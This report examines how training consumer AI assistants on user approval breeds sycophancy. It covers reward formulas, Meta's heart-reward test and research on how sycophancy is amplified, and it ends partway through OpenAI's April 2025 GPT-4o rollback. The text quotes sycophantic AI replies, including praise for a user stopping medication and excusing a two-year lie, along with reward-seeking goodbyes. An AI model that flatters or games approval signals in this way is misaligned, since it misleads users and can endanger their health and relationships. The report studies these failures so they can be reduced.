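# User trust and user well-being in consumer AI: how optimising for one can harm the other, and how the harm is reduced

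## What trust and well-being mean, and how companies measure them

Consumer AI assistants are chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, that people use for homework, code, recipes and medical questions, and increasingly for advice about their own lives. The companies that make them need users' trust, because people seldom keep using a product they distrust. Users want to be better off for having used the assistant. Most of the time one answer achieves both aims, as when a correct explanation of a tax form earns trust and helps the user. The aims conflict when the most pleasing answer is not the most helpful one, because companies judge their assistants, and partly train them, by what users like, trust and come back to.

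Researchers at Stanford asked a model whether it was wrong to pretend to a girlfriend, for two years, to be unemployed. The reply, which appears in Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), called the behaviour "unconventional" and put it down to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship". A user could easily give this reply a thumbs-up, because it is fluent and kind and sounds considered. But it leaves out the girlfriend, who spent two years believing something false, and gives the user no reason to tell her. A reply that said "you lied to her and you should own up" would probably get a lower score and do more good. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran experiments on quarrels of this sort in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. Participants rated the affirming replies higher, but came away less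 willing to make amends.

### Trust, and the two ways it goes wrong

The most widely used definition of trust comes from the study of workplaces. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. Asking a chatbot for a limerick requires no trust in this sense, because the user has nothing to lose if the answer is bad. Trust also differs from predictability. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, employees can predict the punishment and will keep bad news to themselves.

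Mayer and colleagues traced trust to three qualities that the truster perceives in the other party. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so a manager may trust an analyst with figures but not with an important customer. Benevolence is the wish to do the truster good, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is keeping to principles that the truster accepts. Because all three are perceptions, a warm tone can make an assistant seem more benevolent without making it any better at judging a relationship. This report therefore uses "trustworthiness" to mean how far an assistant deserves reliance, whatever the user feels about it.

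Lee and See applied the idea to machines in *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review. They treated trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, with intentions in between, and noted that either can occur without the other. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. Conversely, someone with nobody else to ask at two in the morning may rely on a chatbot without trusting it much. For consumer assistants, a workable definition of trust is a user's willingness to rely on the assistant when a mistake would have consequences.

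Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do for the task at hand. Overtrust leads to misuse. Lee and See described pilots who trusted an autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Distrust leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. Chatbot users can make both errors. Yocco, in *The Psychology Of Trust In AI*, a 2025 guide for product designers, cites lawyers who filed court papers full of precedents that an AI had invented. A user who ignores an assistant's sound advice to see a doctor trusts it too little.

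Trust can also be calibrated to individual functions of a system. Lee and See used the term functional specificity for how far a person's trust attaches to one function rather than to the whole system. Chatbots make this difficult because they give every kind of answer in the same box and in the same confident prose. A user who has watched an assistant repair forty spreadsheets has learned almost nothing about its judgement of quarrels, but the two kinds of answer look alike. It is also hard to say how much trust in an assistant's relationship advice would be right, because there is no agreed way to score such advice, unlike in the aviation examples, where engineers can count an autopilot's failures.

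### Well-being and harm

Well-being is how a person's life goes over days, weeks or longer. It includes how they feel and how they function, such as whether they sleep, work, keep up friendships and make their own decisions. Mood at the end of a chat is much narrower and can change in the opposite direction. For example, an honest reply may upset someone for an evening but help them keep a friendship. Reassurance without any criticism may comfort them now but encourage emotional overdependence later, a risk that *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) raised about chatbots' advice.

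Psychologists have standard questionnaires for the different time scales. The Positive and Negative Affect Schedule measures mood by having people rate how strongly they feel each of twenty emotions. On the WHO-5 Well-Being Index, people rate five statements about the past two weeks, such as whether they felt calm and relaxed, and their answers are converted to a score from 0 to 100. The Satisfaction With Life Scale has people rate five statements about their life as a whole, and researchers concerned about isolation often add the UCLA Loneliness Scale. A company can't get any of these scores from its server logs. It has to survey users, repeat the survey weeks later, and compare them with similar people who used the assistant differently, because lonely people may seek out chatbots in the first place.

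Damage mitigation means reducing how often an assistant harms its users, or how badly. Retraining a model so that it endorses fewer reckless plans lowers the frequency of harm, while showing a crisis line to a suicidal user may lower the severity. Even rare harms deserve attention because assistants have so many users. As of December 2026, OpenAI puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion, though multiple accounts, devices and cookies can cause one person to be counted several times, as Radar Digital reported in *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. If an assistant with that many users harmed one in ten thousand of them each week, it would harm 120,000 people. Likewise, a safeguard that wrongly interrupted one user in a hundred would interrupt 12 million.

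### How a company makes an assistant

Engineers first train an assistant's neural network to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. This stage, called pre-training, produces a base model that can continue a passage but does not reliably answer questions. Engineers then fine-tune the model on example answers. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) says that these examples come from people or existing models.

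In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model prompts, scores its responses with a set of reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. When the scores come from people's ratings, engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. They often train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which response people would prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. OpenAI said that in choosing signals it considers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The relative weights of the signals affect how the finished assistant behaves.

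The company then tests the candidate. As of 2025, OpenAI used automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, long conversations with expert staff, and safety evaluations. Finally, it ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. If the results look good, the company launches the model and begins the process again. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, in about a year.

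Companies use user approval twice in this process, as a reward in training and as evidence for the launch. This makes the A/B test a weaker check than it looks. If users' ratings favour a bad habit, training can instil it, and the test will tend to miss it because it relies on much the same ratings.

### Sycophancy

The model behaviour that most concerns researchers is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising the user when the facts do not warrant it. Early studies tested whether a model would go along with an easily checked false claim, such as that Nice is the capital of France. Requests for personal advice rarely contain such claims, so Cheng and colleagues proposed a broader notion, social sycophancy, which is unwarranted affirmation of the user's actions, perspective or self-image, even where no factual claim is at stake. A reply can flatter the user in this way while disagreeing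 with them, as when someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model answers "You did what's right for you".

The term draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman's account of "face", the self-image a person tries to keep up in company. People want others to approve of them (positive face) and not to impose on them (negative face), and a reply can pander to either wish. In one of the 2025 paper's examples, a longboarder who has had some bad falls and a near miss with a car asks how to become more fearless. GPT-4o offers strategies for doing so, while a human adviser answers that the fear is normal and a good ally. GPT-4o's reply contains no false statement and hardly any praise, but it accepts a premise that could get the user hurt.

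Cheng and colleagues judged whether models affirm users too much by comparing their replies with human ones. Across eight models, 76% of replies to open-ended personal questions offered emotional validation, against 22% of human replies, and 90% accepted the user's framing, against 60%. The 60% figure is a reason for caution, since it shows that people also accept the framing of most questions, and usually there is nothing wrong with doing so. For moral judgements, the researchers used a Reddit forum where posters ask whether they behaved badly and readers vote. One poster had left bags of rubbish hanging on a branch in a park without bins. Readers blamed the poster, but GPT-4o's reply called the intention to clean up "commendable". The forum's verdicts reflect its own norms and the opinion of only one online crowd, but Cheng and colleagues got similar results in 2026 with judgements from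 paid online workers.

Sycophancy differs from hallucination, in which a model produces statements with no basis in reality. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) points out that a sycophantic answer may be entirely accurate, in which case fact-checking will not catch it. The paper also distinguishes sycophancy, which aims to please the other person, from empathy, which aims to understand them. This distinction suits people better than software, which, as the paper acknowledges, has no intentions. Evaluators therefore have to check whether an assistant's reply recognises the user's feeling while leaving the judgement open, or also endorses the user's judgement.

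### What the trust metrics record, and what they miss

A trust metric is any number that a company uses as a sign of trust or satisfaction. The simplest is the thumbs-up rate. Each rating records what one user thought of one answer, usually moments after reading it. OpenAI considers the thumbs-down informative, since it usually means that something went wrong. The thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because a user may press it for an answer that is right, merely agreeable, or wrong in a way the user cannot detect. The ratings also leave out users who never press either button and other people affected by an answer, such as a user's girlfriend.

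In a side-by-side comparison, the user sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. This removes some noise, because generous and harsh raters can both say which answer they prefer. But the user still chooses immediately, and the choice shows only which of the two answers they prefer. If both answers flatter the user, the company learns which flattery they prefer but nothing about the flattery itself. Preference models are also trained on such choices. Cheng and colleagues examined several collections of them and found that the preferred answers tended to be more socially sycophantic.

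Surveys measure trust more directly. Yocco suggests that users rate statements such as "I am confident in the AI's output" from 1 to 7. Academics have longer scales, such as the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, which scores belief in a system's capability separately from belief in its integrity. Checking whether users' trust is calibrated also requires measuring the system's actual performance on the same task, because trust can vary even when accuracy is the same. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) showed 364 people a run of 14 images that an AI had supposedly classified. A control group saw no mistakes. Everyone else saw exactly one, yet their trust varied with how serious the mistake was and where in the run it fell. A product might therefore score higher just because its sessions happened to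 end on a success. Flattery has a similar effect. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the affirming version scored higher on both capability and integrity.

Return rate is the share of users who come back within some period, such as a week. It is useful because it records what people do rather than what they say. However, it measures reliance without showing the reason for it, which may be satisfaction, habit, loneliness or the lack of an alternative. It can also fall when the product helps, because a user who settles a quarrel after one blunt answer has no reason to ask again.

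Total time spent in an app does not show whether the user benefited. OpenAI advertised in 2026 that people spend four times as long in ChatGPT as in the next largest AI app, but an hour there may be spent working productively, failing to get a usable answer, or using the app instead of seeing a friend. More detailed behavioural measures also need interpretation. Yocco recommends tracking how often users correct an assistant's output or check it elsewhere, but acknowledges that checking can be a sign either of low trust or of a user sensibly judging how much to trust the assistant.

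## How user approval becomes a training target

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, so an assistant's behaviour depends on how engineers turn people's ratings into scores. If the raters like flattery, their ratings can raise the scores of flattering answers and make the assistant more flattering, even if no one at the company chose this.

### From a rating to a changed model

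Side-by-side comparisons are the easiest ratings to follow. The preference model trained on them gives each answer a score, called its reward. Engineers usually assume that the gap between two rewards determines how often people would pick one answer over the other:

probability of picking A over B = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the reward, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) turns any gap into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, give the loss that training then reduces, averaged over all the comparisons:

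loss = −log σ(r(picked) − r(turned down))

The loss is about 0.13 when the picked answer scores 2 points higher than the other and about 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower, so training raises the scores of picked answers and lowers the scores of the others. The formula does not include the rater's reason for picking an answer, so an answer picked for its good advice counts exactly as much as one picked for a compliment.

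Companies can combine this reward with their other signals in a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

OpenAI added thumbs ratings to its own set of signals for one update in April 2025.

If the program simply maximised R, it could drift into text that scores well and reads badly, or is not even grammatical. Engineers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The program maximises the average of R minus β times the drift, where drift is a standard measure of how far the new model's probabilities differ from the old ones (the Kullback-Leibler divergence). This problem has an exact solution:

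new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(R/β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and a constant for each prompt makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula gives the optimum that training aims for, though real training only approximates it. When β is small, the penalty is weak and minor differences in reward have large effects on the probabilities.

In an invented example, a user asks for an opinion on a plan to open a café, and the plan leaves out the rent. An honest answer that mentions the rent scores 0.80 on quality and 0.60 on approval. A flattering answer scores 0.60 on quality and 0.75 on approval. If approval has weight w and quality has weight 1 − w, the honest answer's total is 0.80 − 0.20w and the flattering answer's is 0.60 + 0.15w. The flattering answer has the higher total when w is above 4/7, or about 0.57.

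Now suppose that β is 0.05 and that these are the only two answers the model gives. A reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds between them by exp(0.1/0.05), or about 7.4. If the starting model flattered 20% of the time, training would have these results:

| Weight on approval | Honest answer's reward | Flattering answer's reward | Flattering share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.5% |
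| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.675 | 13% |
| 0.57 (4/7) | 0.686 | 0.686 | 20% |
| 0.86 (6/7) | 0.629 | 0.729 | 65% |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 83% |

Training starts to make flattery more common than it was when the weight on approval passes 4/7, but approval does damage well below that. At a weight of 0.50, flattery would fall from 20% to 13%, and the company might see this as a success, although training on quality alone would have reduced flattery to 0.5%.

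Thumbs ratings need different treatment because they don't come in pairs. One user might like an answer about tax while another dislikes an answer about a rash. Engineers can train a reward model to predict the chance of a thumbs-up and use that prediction as the reward. Or they can skip the reward model and use Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed. KTO is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and feel losses more strongly than equal gains.

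KTO measures how much more likely training has made an answer using s, the logarithm of the answer's new probability divided by its old one. It compares s with a reference point z, an estimate of how far the model has drifted in general. Training raises the value of each rated answer, which is σ(k(s − z)) for a thumbs-up and σ(k(z − s)) for a thumbs-down, where k is a constant. If the model makes a liked answer more likely only through a change that affects all its answers, z rises too and the value hardly changes. To raise the value much, the model has to learn what distinguishes liked answers from disliked ones. Engineers can also give the rarer kind of rating more weight. With one thumbs-up for every ten thumbs-downs, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest counting each thumbs-up 10 to 15 times as heavily as each thumbs-down.

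In tests, KTO matched or beat training on pairs of answers, even with up to 90% of the good examples removed. This makes ratings from a consumer app far more usable for training, but those ratings can also directly teach the model whatever distinguishes the answers users like, including flattery.

### Goodhart's law, and a test at Meta

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Before a model is trained on ratings, highly rated answers tend to be good, because quality is one of the main things that earns a high rating. Training then reinforces whatever raises the rating, including things that have nothing to do with quality.

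*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta used approval from its own users as a training signal for its chatbot, Meta AI. The signal was the heart, or "Love", that people can attach to a reply. It was a plausible signal because new users who gave hearts at a rate 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The researchers trained a model on a million replies to predict hearts. Across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been optimised for hearts, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in how often users gave them.

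The researchers then trained three versions of the chatbot, all with weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. They gave predicted heart reactions from users a weight of 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the second version and 0.3 in the third. Each reward had its own set of prompts, and the weights determined how training was divided between the rewards. In a live A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the second version got 9.7% more hearts than the baseline and the third got 28% more. Helpfulness, as scored by a separate reward model, fell by about 4% and 16% respectively. The chatbot also became bubblier. Users often give a heart to a friendly farewell, so the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the third version sometimes said it turn after turn to people who had shown no sign of leaving.

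Predictions of hearts remained fairly accurate, but hearts were no longer a reliable sign of a useful reply. Helpfulness may have fallen partly because giving hearts more weight in training left less for everything else, since Han and colleagues found that hearts and helpfulness generally rose together. That can't explain the goodbyes, however. A person can spot the goodbyes by reading a few transcripts, whereas a slight increase in undeserved agreement would be much harder to see.

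### Why approval misleads

Early evidence that people like agreement comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023). In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, they analysed 15,000 comparisons from a public collection that Anthropic had used to train assistants. They had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each comparison differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views, then fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from these features. The model predicted 71.3% of choices correctly on comparisons it had not seen, about as well as a large preference model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best, and no single feature shifted the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also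 made an answer more likely to be chosen. A model trained on these choices therefore learns both to be truthful and to agree with the user, but it cannot do both when the user is wrong.

A separate problem is that a rater who compares two answers on the spot can't know how the advice turned out. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe this as a problem of assigning credit, because regret or progress towards a goal may appear only weeks later, after many conversations and other events in the user's life. Ratings are immediate and plentiful, so training relies on them instead. *RLHS* (2025) argues that when chatbots advise customers, on-the-spot satisfaction gives them an incentive to manipulate what users expect. For example, a customer who wrongly believes that a television has the right sockets is happy until it arrives. This problem can arise even if users don't like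 being agreed with, because their ratings reflect how they expect the advice to turn out.

Raters also miss errors. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and paired a convincing answer endorsing each one with an answer that corrected it and explained why. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without access to the internet. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 showed a similar pattern. On the hardest group, it scored the false answer higher 45% of the time, and 95% of the time when the correction came without an explanation. The researchers made the test deliberately hard by choosing each false answer as the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts. The crowdworkers had no stake in the misconceptions, so they chose false answers because they couldn't spot the errors, not because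 the answers flattered them.

Finally, few people rate anything. About 0.1% of Meta AI's messages got a heart, mostly in conversations about personal writing, recommendations and bonding with the AI. Han and colleagues had to oversample these messages to make them a tenth of the training data. The resulting model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it marked down justified refusals, which users tend not to reward with hearts. Training the assistant on this model's scores changes its answers for everyone, including people who ask about drug doses and never press the heart.

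These problems need different remedies. Collecting more ratings of the same kind reduces random noise but doesn't correct for raters' shared preference for agreement. Even a perfectly representative panel would not know how the advice turned out.

### When training amplifies agreement

A bias in the ratings doesn't always make the trained model more sycophantic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when it does, using the exponential formula above. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here, so in their paper a larger β means stronger optimisation.) Take a prompt in which the user states something false, and sort the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct. If the starting model agrees with probability p, then

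change in the probability of agreeing = p(1 − p) × (M_agree − M_correct) / Z

where M is the average of exp(R/β) over answers of each kind and Z is the average over all answers. The café example fits: with p = 0.2 and a weight of 6/7 on approval, the formula gives a rise of 45 percentage points, from 20% to 65%.

Training increases agreement only if agreeing answers have a higher average of exp(R/β) than corrections. When optimisation is gentle, this means they must earn more reward on average. When it is strong, the exponential gives so much weight to top scores that a few agreeing answers with exceptional rewards can make training increase agreement, even if corrections score better on average. The effect also depends on the starting model sometimes agreeing and sometimes correcting. If it almost never endorses the false claim, p(1 − p) is close to zero and there is little agreement to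 amplify.

Shapira and colleagues then traced the reward gap back to the raters. If the preference model's assumption about choices holds, agreement earns more reward on average exactly when the log-odds of raters choosing it, averaged over all pairings of an agreeing answer with a correcting one, are above zero. A preference for agreement in most pairings does not guarantee this. Suppose, as an invented example, that raters pick the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairings out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the agreeing answer is outrageous. The nine pairings add about 3.6 to the total log-odds and the tenth subtracts about 4.6, so the reward favours correction on average.

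Raters may favour agreement because they find it kinder or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. They did not test this, but nearly all thumbs ratings are given this way, so the possibility should worry anyone who trains on them.

To test the rest of the theory, the researchers took a set of factual questions where the user was mistaken, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers earned the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Generating more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. These results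 support the mechanism well, but they also mean that reward favoured correcting the user on most prompts. The mathematics assumes unlimited rating data and perfect optimisation, so it predicts the direction of the change in sycophancy better than its size.

Sycophancy can also spread through data in which no rater rewarded it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how often OLMo 3, an open model with public training data, abandoned a correct multiple-choice answer when the user objected. The rate was 12% after training on example answers and 32% after the next stage, which used about 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The pairs looked harmless, since a user corrected a fact in only 11 of them and the assistant never gave in to a wrong correction.

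The cause was which models had written the answers. In nearly half the pairs, a large model wrote the better answer and a small model the worse one, and the large model happened to give in to objections 22.5 times as often. Training on the contrast between their answers passed this habit to the trained model. Its sycophancy rate was 35% when Blank and colleagues trained on those pairs alone, and 0.6% when they swapped the labels so that the small model's answers counted as better. Across 15 pairs of writer models, the ratio of the writers' sycophancy rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate. KTO and five other training methods passed the habit on at least as strongly as the original method, while training only on the better answers had less than half the effect. A company could therefore delete every flattering example from its data and still produce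 a more sycophantic model.

### How much of the blame belongs to approval

User approval is a good training signal for many tasks. Anderson and colleagues, who want assistants trained for long-term well-being, accept that it works well when the user can judge success immediately, as with working code or a clear explanation. Agreeing with the user is also often correct. If a user says that Paris is the capital of France, a rater who prefers "yes" to a quibble is not rewarding sycophancy.

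In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) addressed this objection by checking whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In the Anthropic collection that Sharma and colleagues had used, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points; the rest were ties. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on pairs of answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose raters were recruited in five countries to capture diverse values. Much of the preference for agreeable answers involved claims that deserved agreement.

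This weakens the idea that raters simply prefer flattery, but it is less reassuring about personal advice. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap in Chatbot Arena was 23.4 points in favour of the more agreeable answer, while in Community Alignment it was 2.3 points in favour of the less agreeable one. Voters in Chatbot Arena choose what they like, much as users of a consumer app do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these data, so they can't say how much sycophancy the gaps would produce, but under the exponential formula there is no reason to assume that a small bias stays small.

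Replacing users with an AI judge does not remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small model under 20 such sets of rules, and under 20 opposite sets. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% under the original rules and 36.9% under the opposite ones, and the gap grew throughout training. The effect was modest, and they had picked values likely to show it. With values picked at random, the difference was sometimes reversed.

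Another objection is that models learn to agree before anyone rates them. Pre-training text is full of people deferring to professors and humouring each other. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from base model to finished assistant, and found that this is true of one kind of sycophancy. When a prompt included a wrong suggestion, such as "I think the answer is B", every base model shifted towards it. Base models also gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger, and the finished assistants ranked sources in almost the same order.

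By contrast, base models mostly kept their correct answers when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The released assistants abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had held with low confidence, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held with the most confidence. So models pick up this habit of giving way after pre-training, but not necessarily from ratings. In the Tülu 3 family, the habit was strongest after training on example answers, and the preference stage reduced it; in the OLMo 2 family, it grew at every stage. These were fairly small models answering multiple-choice questions, so the results are weak evidence of whether a model will praise a bad café plan.

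Sharma and colleagues found hints of the same thing in 2023. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. During that stage it became more likely to tailor feedback to the user's tastes and to repeat the user's mistakes, but not all other forms of sycophancy increased. The researchers concluded that if the preference model had strongly penalised sycophancy, training should have removed it, wherever it came from. This is still consistent with later evidence. The swapped labels in the OLMo 3 experiment show that training can remove sycophancy, although the model in that experiment was learning to favour the answers of a much weaker model, so no company would want to release it.

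## The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Some of OpenAI's testers had sensed a problem before the release, but the company relied on an A/B test in which users liked the new version. OpenAI explained what had happened in a short post that week and a longer post-mortem on 2 May. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others anonymously because they feared for their jobs.

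### Return rate becomes a measure of success

Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told the reporters that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. This was controversial at a company that had judged its work by whether its demonstrations impressed people, and colleagues asked Turley why usage mattered. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure. An OpenAI spokesperson defended the measure as a sign that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to", though it does not show why people return.

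OpenAI also trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger ziyunli in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". It helped make GPT-4o popular, but early versions that relied heavily on it improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning.

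### From the A/B test to the rollback

For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o, each trained in a slightly different way. They kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests, then tried these on some users. The winner was known internally as HH. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's post-mortem confirms only that the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. It lists "usage patterns" among the things that tests with users measure, but does not mention whether users came back daily.

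Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tested HH by hand in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". A member of the team told the Times that HH felt off, was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI gave a milder account. It acknowledged that some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but wrote that testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, partly because some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI doesn't count the Slack discussion as testing. If the three employees are right, people at the company had identified the problem before the launch.

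According to both accounts, OpenAI had to decide whether its testers' impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good scores, and it chose to launch. It later described this as "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, when Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality".

Complaints began right away. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025) describes a more worrying example, in which a user who announced a plan to stop taking medication got a reply that began "I am so proud of you". OpenAI later acknowledged that the update had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

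Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. This can be done quickly because it requires no retraining. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday, Altman said the rollback was complete for free users and would hopefully reach paying users later that day, Fortune reported.

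It is still unclear why the public reaction differed so much from the A/B test. The Times attributes the complaints to OpenAI's "most vocal users", who may not be typical, so many people may have gone on liking HH. Flattery may also be pleasant in a single answer but irritating after two days. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's post from that week, supports this second explanation by faulting the company for not fully considering how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A longer A/B test might have helped if people tired of the flattery, but if most of them never did, a larger or longer test of the same kind would have favoured HH even more clearly.

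### What OpenAI thinks went wrong in training

In the short post, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the post-mortem, it added that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One was the new reward based on thumbs ratings, which would dilute the other rewards in the weighted sum unless engineers raised the weights of those rewards. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

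Several changes might each leave the weight on approval below a threshold like the one in the café example, but together push it above. This would explain how a company could test every change and still miss the problem.

OpenAI called this an "early assessment" and said that the changes "may have played a part". It did not publish the reward weights or report retraining HH without the thumbs reward, so the diagnosis is plausible but unproven. Meta's experiment with hearts is stronger evidence for the general mechanism, because Meta varied how much training relied on user approval.

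The Times gives a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* reports a third, from Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". A faulty system message would help explain why OpenAI tried changing the prompt first, but it was probably not the whole cause, because OpenAI later replaced the model as well.

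### Why the checks missed it

OpenAI ran four main kinds of check before the launch, and none of them measured sycophancy.

| Check | What it measured | Why it missed the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness, on prepared sets of prompts | They were too narrow and shallow to reveal sycophancy |
| Expert testing | Whether answers felt helpful, respectful and consistent with OpenAI's rules | Some testers noticed that something was off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the numbers |
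| Safety evaluations | Mostly whether the model would help a malicious user, plus its answers on topics such as suicide and health | Sycophancy can harm users who have no bad intentions |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage | Users may like the answers that harm them |

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, though it could have had one. Its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and the Times reported that some AI experts were astounded that OpenAI lacked one.

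The testers were the only people in the process who judged the model's manner directly, and favourable results from tests that didn't measure sycophancy were no reason to dismiss their concerns. Testers' hunches are sometimes wrong, and a company that cancelled every update that felt slightly off would also lose good ones, but OpenAI could have measured the model's sycophancy with a few days of targeted testing.

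### The version that OpenAI restored

The rollback restored GG, a version from late March that OpenAI described as having "more balanced responses". During the weekend of the complaints, Altman posted that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made ChatGPT's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these updates included GG. BGR's *The ChatGPT Personality Update That Drove Everyone Crazy Was Finally Fixed* shows that he posted this before the rollback, so OpenAI knowingly restored a version that its chief executive considered too sycophantic. According to the Times, OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG had improved ChatGPT's maths, science and coding.

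If OpenAI first introduced the thumbs reward with HH, that reward can't have caused the sycophancy in GG, the March version. Training on side-by-side choices may have contributed, because raters in such comparisons also tend to favour agreement, but neither OpenAI nor the Times identifies a cause.

The choice mattered because hundreds of millions of people went back to using GG. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases do not show how many crises ChatGPT caused, or which version each person was using. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default model with GPT-5, which validated users less.

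### What OpenAI promised, and what it did

In the post-mortem, OpenAI said that it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised six broader changes:

- It would formally approve each model's behaviour before launch, and would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as grounds to block a release even when A/B results looked good.
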